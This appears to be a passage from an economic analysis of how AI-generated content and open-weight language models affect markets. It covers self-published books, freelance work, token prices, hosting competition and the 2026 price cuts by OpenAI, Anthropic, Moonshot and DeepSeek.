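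How people buy seems to matter more than whether they are buying pictures or words. The markets for stock pictures and self-published books are both open to new sellers, and both filled with AI work. Freelance job posts fell for both writing and design. A business that needs a product description has less reason to commission one when ChatGPT can write it in seconds. The exception is Mihuashi, where commissions, mostly from individuals, grew.

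Prices are the hardest measure to compare. AI books in the sample cost $7.93 on average and other books $16.53, but the second average includes specialist and traditionally published books, so much of the difference may have nothing to do with AI.

Authors may also have sustained their output better than picture sellers because readers follow authors. Someone who enjoyed a detective novel may look for the next one by the same writer, while few buyers of stock pictures care who took them. This would protect established authors more than beginners, who have no readers yet.

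A novel takes hours to read, so buyers can't judge it at a glance as they can a picture. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes books as goods whose quality is hard to assess before purchase, and AI makes this harder because readers can no longer infer much about the rest of a book from a fluent first page. Even professionals can misjudge a book. In 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an outside analysis found that AI had written much of it.

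The stock-picture site labels AI images, whereas Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated text but does not tell buyers. Weak books can therefore keep selling a few copies each. Krass, in *AI-Assisted Writing*, describes an author who published 200 AI-written romances under 21 pen names in a year and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, or about 250 per book. Selling that few copies can be a good return when a novel takes a day to write instead of a year.

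### Cheap access or open weights?

None of these studies shows that open-weight models changed a text market. Most early AI text came from closed services. In an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, 45% used AI for their work, and 85% of those used ChatGPT. Krass mentions a man with 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT. The book studies identify AI text but not the model that wrote it. Stevens counted only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a firm that replaced freelancers with an open model would not be counted as an AI buyer.

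The freelance study gives some reason to think that free weights were unnecessary for the fall in posts. Writing posts fell by 30% before July 2023. At that time, the only open language models were much weaker than ChatGPT or were not licensed for commercial use. Design posts fell less, by 17%, although Stable Diffusion was free and nearly as good as its closed rivals. Writing and design differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but free weights clearly were not required for a large fall.

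As with stock pictures, free weights save the seller very little. A 90,000-word novel is roughly 120,000 tokens, so at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a closed model would write a full draft for $1.20 and ten drafts for $12. An author who expects to sell 250 copies would publish the book with or without free weights.

Open models could still matter in less direct ways. They may help keep closed services cheap, as with images, and they can write material that closed services block, such as explicit sex scenes. Writers can also retrain them on their own books.

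The second possibility would be the easiest to test. Researchers could compare releases of explicit romance with releases of other romance before and after a strong open model came out. If only the explicit books increased, free weights would be the likely cause, provided that closed services had not relaxed their rules at the same time. Another test would use a country that blocks the main closed services. The NovelAI leak was a similar case for images, since it reached artists in China who had few other image generators. The best test would use a model that people could download some time before they could use it through a cheap website. Developers such as DeepSeek often offer both at once, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

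A detector that identified which model wrote a passage would allow a more direct count. Researchers could run it on the 14,419 novels to measure what share of AI books came from open models and whether that share jumped after releases such as Llama 2 or DeepSeek's R1. The count would miss any effect that open models had on the price of closed ones. To study that effect, researchers would need dated price lists from the closed services, so they could check whether those services cut prices soon after a comparable open model appeared and whether more books followed.

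## Open language models in business software

Business software has dated price lists, the kind of data needed to study open models' effect on books. An application such as a coding assistant or a contract checker usually sends text to a language model on someone else's servers, and the application's maker pays for every token. This charge is tiny for a novelist, but AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, according to Infostart, a Hungarian news site summarising a Financial Times report. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the average price American firms paid at $0.68 per million tokens, down from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026. At $0.68, AT&T's tokens would cost about $11 million a year.

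### Many sellers for one model

Open weights can lower this cost because many companies can sell the same model. OpenAI decides who may sell GPT-6, but anyone with enough chips can host DeepSeek's V4 Flash. If one host charges far more than its costs, another can offer the same model for less, and application makers can switch easily. Competition should push the price towards the cost of computing. Closed developers then have to lower their prices, at least for models that an open one could replace.

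This works fairly well for cheaper models. In July 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash, while the cheapest other host charged $0.18, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.5 API providers* lists 19 sellers of that model, and the cheapest charged 35% less than Moonshot. Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers* lists 22 sellers of the newer K2.6. The biggest discount was 22%, and half of the sellers, counting Moonshot, charged Moonshot's price or more.

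Kimi K3 shows how weak the effect can be. Most hosts matched Moonshot's price from the first day. DeepInfra, which also hosts K3, reproduced a comparison of nine sellers' prices in November. Eight still charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the ninth charged less only for input. DeepInfra's own price was 5% lower than Moonshot's.

K3's price does not seem to have fallen to the cost of computing. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* reports that one Nvidia B200 chip can process 3,976 tokens a second on coding-agent work while each user receives 50 tokens a second. At a rent of $1.73 an hour, a million tokens cost

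$1.73 ÷ (3,976 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000,000) = $0.12,

or $0.18 at the retail rent of $2.60. Much of this text is probably repeated, because a coding agent sends the earlier conversation again at every step. Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million tokens for repeated input, but even that lowest rate is well above the cost of the chips. The calculation leaves out staff and idle chips, and faster service costs more, so the real margin is smaller than it looks.

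Moonshot's licence may help explain the matching prices, since nearly every host needs an agreement with the company. Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reports that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the income. A host that gives up 30% has to charge 1.43 times its costs to break even, which would raise the $0.18 to $0.26. That is still below $0.30, so revenue sharing alone does not explain the prices. K3's size also limits the number of competitors, and the agreements may contain undisclosed conditions on price.

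Hosts compete more on service. In the November comparison, their speeds ranged from 47 to 228 tokens a second, and one host failed on 2.3% of requests while the others failed on none. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* puts the cost of a task at $1.81 on Nebius and $1.93 on DigitalOcean, even though the price per token is the same, perhaps because some hosts recognise repeated text more often and charge a lower rate for it.

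### How much businesses use open models

Vercel runs a gateway that connects developers' software to models from many companies. Open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Their share in December 2025 was 7% according to Infostart and 10% according to TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed*.

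These shares cover only one gateway, whose customers can switch models by changing one line of code and so probably switch more often than other firms. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) explains that the open-weight share counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. It leaves out models from Alibaba and Meta, and anything that companies run on their own machines without the gateway.

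| Source and date (2026) | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel, August | Tokens sent through its gateway | 56% |
| Vercel, August | Spending through its gateway, at list prices | 14% |
| Vercel, June | Enterprise customers running at least one open-weight model | about 12% |
| AT&T, about September | One company's AI workload | about 40% |
| Ramp, August | AI-buying firms that pay for platforms offering many models | 6.4% |

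A few heavy users can dominate a count of tokens. In June, open models processed 29% of the gateway's tokens (Constellation Research, *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, 2026), but only one in eight enterprise customers used them. AT&T, a very heavy user, adapts open models with its own data and wants to run 70% of its workload on them within a year. A smaller firm may lack the data and staff to do the same.

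Ramp treats payments to model-serving platforms as a rough sign that a firm uses open models. These platforms also sell access to closed models, so some of the 6.4% may use no open model at all. But the measure also misses firms that run open models on their own servers or rent them from a large cloud company. The share was 4.5% in January, and Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told IT Brew that the growth was "marginal but meaningful" and that interest jumps whenever a new Chinese model gets attention.

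Few of these firms have given up closed models. In June, 96.4% of those using the platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Their median AI spending was $248 per employee, compared with $10.59 for all firms that buy AI. They seem to use open models to do more with AI rather than to spend less on it.

Vercel's data for July fit this explanation. Open models' share of tokens rose from 29% to 36%, but total tokens grew by 59%, so the number going to closed models still grew by about 43%.

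### Why token share and spending share differ

Suppose a company sends 50 million tokens to a closed model at $5 per million and 50 million to an open model at $0.50. It pays $250 for the first and $25 for the second. The open model handles half the tokens but gets only 9% of the money. In general, if open models have a share t of tokens and cost r times as much per token as closed ones, their share of spending is

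s = rt ÷ (rt + 1 − t).

Rearranging the equation gives r = s(1 − t) ÷ [t(1 − s)], which measures how cheap the open models on Vercel's gateway were. The September figures come from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

| Month in 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Price per token relative to closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% | under 1/10 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 1/6 |
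| August | 56% | 14% | 1/8 |
| September | 71% | 23% | 1/8 |

Open models became relatively more expensive in July because customers began using K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. That month, the investor Tunguz calculated that the median open model near the frontier cost only 15% less than GPT-5.2, while V4 Flash cost about 90% less.

Token share and spending share also differ among closed models. In its first month, Fable 5 made up 6% of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought but 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic models (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*).

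Neither share measures how much useful work a model does, because some models use far more tokens than others to finish the same task. K3 produced 130 million tokens on a set of tests where the median model produced 63 million. Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic* cites tests in which Claude Opus 5 at medium effort matched K3 at its highest setting for about the same cost per task. A business comparing only token prices would have expected K3 to be much cheaper.

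### How fast the price of a given ability falls

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid this problem by measuring what it costs to run a whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any seller charged at the time, with data from April 2024 to late 2025. They then fitted the equation

log P = β₀ + β₁ logit(q) + β₂t + ε,

where P is the cost of running the test, q the model's score, t the time in years and ε whatever remains unexplained. The logit, ln[q ÷ (1 − q)], stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where scores are hard to change. With the score held constant, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year.

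The main results use only models that offered a better score or a lower cost than earlier ones. For these models, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. Better algorithms are one cause, but cheaper chips and smaller profit margins can also lower prices. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models separately. They expected the price of an open model to stay close to the cost of running it, because any company can host one. They then divided the yearly factor by 1.43 to account for chips getting 30% cheaper each year.

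| Test | Yearly fall, all models (90% range) | Yearly fall, open models (90% range) | Open models, without cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 times (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 times |
| Practice AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 times (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 times (0.7–32.2) | Too few models | Too few models |

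The last column is the basis for the estimate that better algorithms alone cut the cost of running models about threefold a year. This happens to match the older catch-up rate, but that rate is for training.

K3 casts some doubt on the assumption that open models sell at cost. This would make the estimate wrong only if margins changed over time, because a host that always charges twice its costs still lowers its price as fast as its costs fall. A bigger weakness is that the result depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open models instead of only the best or cheapest, the yearly fall on GPQA was only a factor of 1.2, with a range that includes no fall. The ranges for all models and for open models also overlap, so the study does not establish how much competition contributed.

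The price of reaching a given score fell, but the average cost of running the tests stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Businesses that keep switching to the best model may likewise pay more, even as the price of last year's level of performance falls sharply.

### The price cuts of 2026

In the second half of 2026, developers of closed and open models cut prices within weeks of each other. The table gives prices per million tokens of input and output. The September prices come from 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (2026), and the K3.1 Pro prices come from Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026).

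| Date | Model | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, after Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, after GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna, after GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, after K3 | $3 / $15 | $2 / $10 |

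DeepSeek and MiniMax also cut prices in October, and MiniMax claimed a 70% reduction in cost, according to PYMNTS.

OpenAI's price cuts in July are the best evidence that open models forced closed developers to respond. OpenAI cut the price of its smallest model by 80% and its middle one by 20%, but left the price of its largest unchanged, so the cuts were deepest where cheap open models compete most directly. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that Luna at its old price would have compared poorly with DeepSeek's V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost.

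But OpenAI had other reasons for the price cuts. *OpenAI slashes prices for Luna and Terra AI models*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI said efficiency gains had partly paid for them. *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI was also considering large cuts in June because it expected Anthropic to make them. Two closed developers can cut prices to compete with each other even without any open models. Ramp's data suggest that customers used open models too little to explain the fall in spending, though the threat of losing customers can lower prices before many of them leave.

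Average prices can also fall without any seller cutting its prices. Vercel's average price per token dropped 13.6% in July because customers sent more of their work to cheap models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5-Nano. If they had kept June's mix of models, the average would have stayed about the same.

### Who gains

Application makers benefit first, because they pay for the tokens. The start-up Detail, which finds software bugs, moved 90% of its workload from Claude and Gemini to GLM and custom models. Other companies use tools that send easy steps to cheap models. Executives at these companies told the Wall Street Journal that the tools can cut the cost of some work by up to 95%, presumably in the best case. Open weights also let application makers build their own models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that Thomson Reuters adapted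 Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, which it had previously used Claude to do, and that the legal software company Harvey trained a model on top of K3.

There seems to be no good public data on whether buyers of these applications pay less as a result. Rival companies can build applications on the same open models, so competition should eventually lead them to pass some of the saving on to buyers. But a company whose legal program has few good substitutes can keep its price the same and make a larger profit. Falling token prices are therefore only indirect evidence that customers pay less for software.

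Hosts have more to sell, but often little distinguishes them from one another. They earn least on small models that many companies offer, and they may have to share their income from K3 with Moonshot.

The developers of open models face a harder problem, because a price that only covers the cost of running a model leaves nothing for training it. DeepSeek's API had a gross margin of 82.9%, according to figures that Nolan cites from The Information. If that margin applied to V4 Flash at $0.28 per million tokens, running the model would cost about $0.05 per million, and even the rival host's price of $0.18 would be well above that. But DeepSeek's high API margin did not cover its other costs, and the company lost about $106 million on revenue of $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026.

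Closed developers still collect much of the money. Anthropic received 64% of spending on Vercel's gateway in August, but the index that Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* describes in November puts its share at only about 32%. Ramp, by contrast, found that the share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose slightly in August, to 43.8%. But among the 1% of firms that spend most on AI, median monthly spending per employee fell 9.7% to $7,205. Summer holidays may explain part of that drop, but Kharazian also attributes it to lower prices and a shift to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own cheaper models.

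### How this differs from the image markets

In July, Vercel's customers bought 59% more tokens at a 13.6% lower average price, so their spending rose 37%. Orders and revenue also rose on Mihuashi as commissions got cheaper, but the study of Mihuashi had wallpapers for comparison. There is no similar comparison to show how much businesses would have increased their use of AI without open models, and agents that work through many steps would have raised the number of tokens anyway.

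Running costs matter more for business software than for image generation. A hobbyist with a suitable graphics card could run Stable Diffusion for little more than the price of electricity. A company with millions of users has to keep paying for chips, even if the weights are free. A hosting provider with efficient machines therefore has an advantage over a firm that downloads the model and runs it itself.

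Reliability also matters more in business software than in art. An artist can throw away a bad picture, but an error in a program that handles customers' orders may go unnoticed until it has done damage. Downloading a model's weights reduces the risk of losing access to it, since nobody can withdraw them. When the US government's restrictions made Fable 5 unavailable for three weeks, many firms reconsidered their dependence on a single developer, The Economist reports. But a firm that runs its own model also has to repair it when it fails.

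Data security gives businesses a reason to want a model's weights, a reason sellers of stock pictures rarely had. According to Infostart, Digital Realty, a data centre operator, built an internal chat program on open models and never sends customer data to outside closed ones. Lower prices from OpenAI would not meet that need. Running an open model through a hosting company only partly meets it, since the data still goes to another company.

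Setting up an open model takes work too. Harman Kaur, technology chief at the security company Tanium, told IT Brew that a firm has to choose a model, decide where to run it and pick the first tasks for it. It also has to test the model and check that the download is safe. Kaur was unsure whether Tanium should offer customers a Chinese model even if it performed better. Smartsheet, which makes work-management software, is mostly staying with Anthropic's and Amazon's models for now because its priority is releasing products quickly.

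The cost of this work helps explain why heavy users switch first. Suppose switching takes $50,000 of staff time and cuts a firm's AI bill by 80%. At Ramp's July median of $11.95 per employee a month, a firm with 100 employees spends about $14,000 a year on AI and would need more than four years to recover the $50,000. At the $7,205 typical of the top 1%, the same firm would spend $8.6 million a year and recover the $50,000 in about three days.
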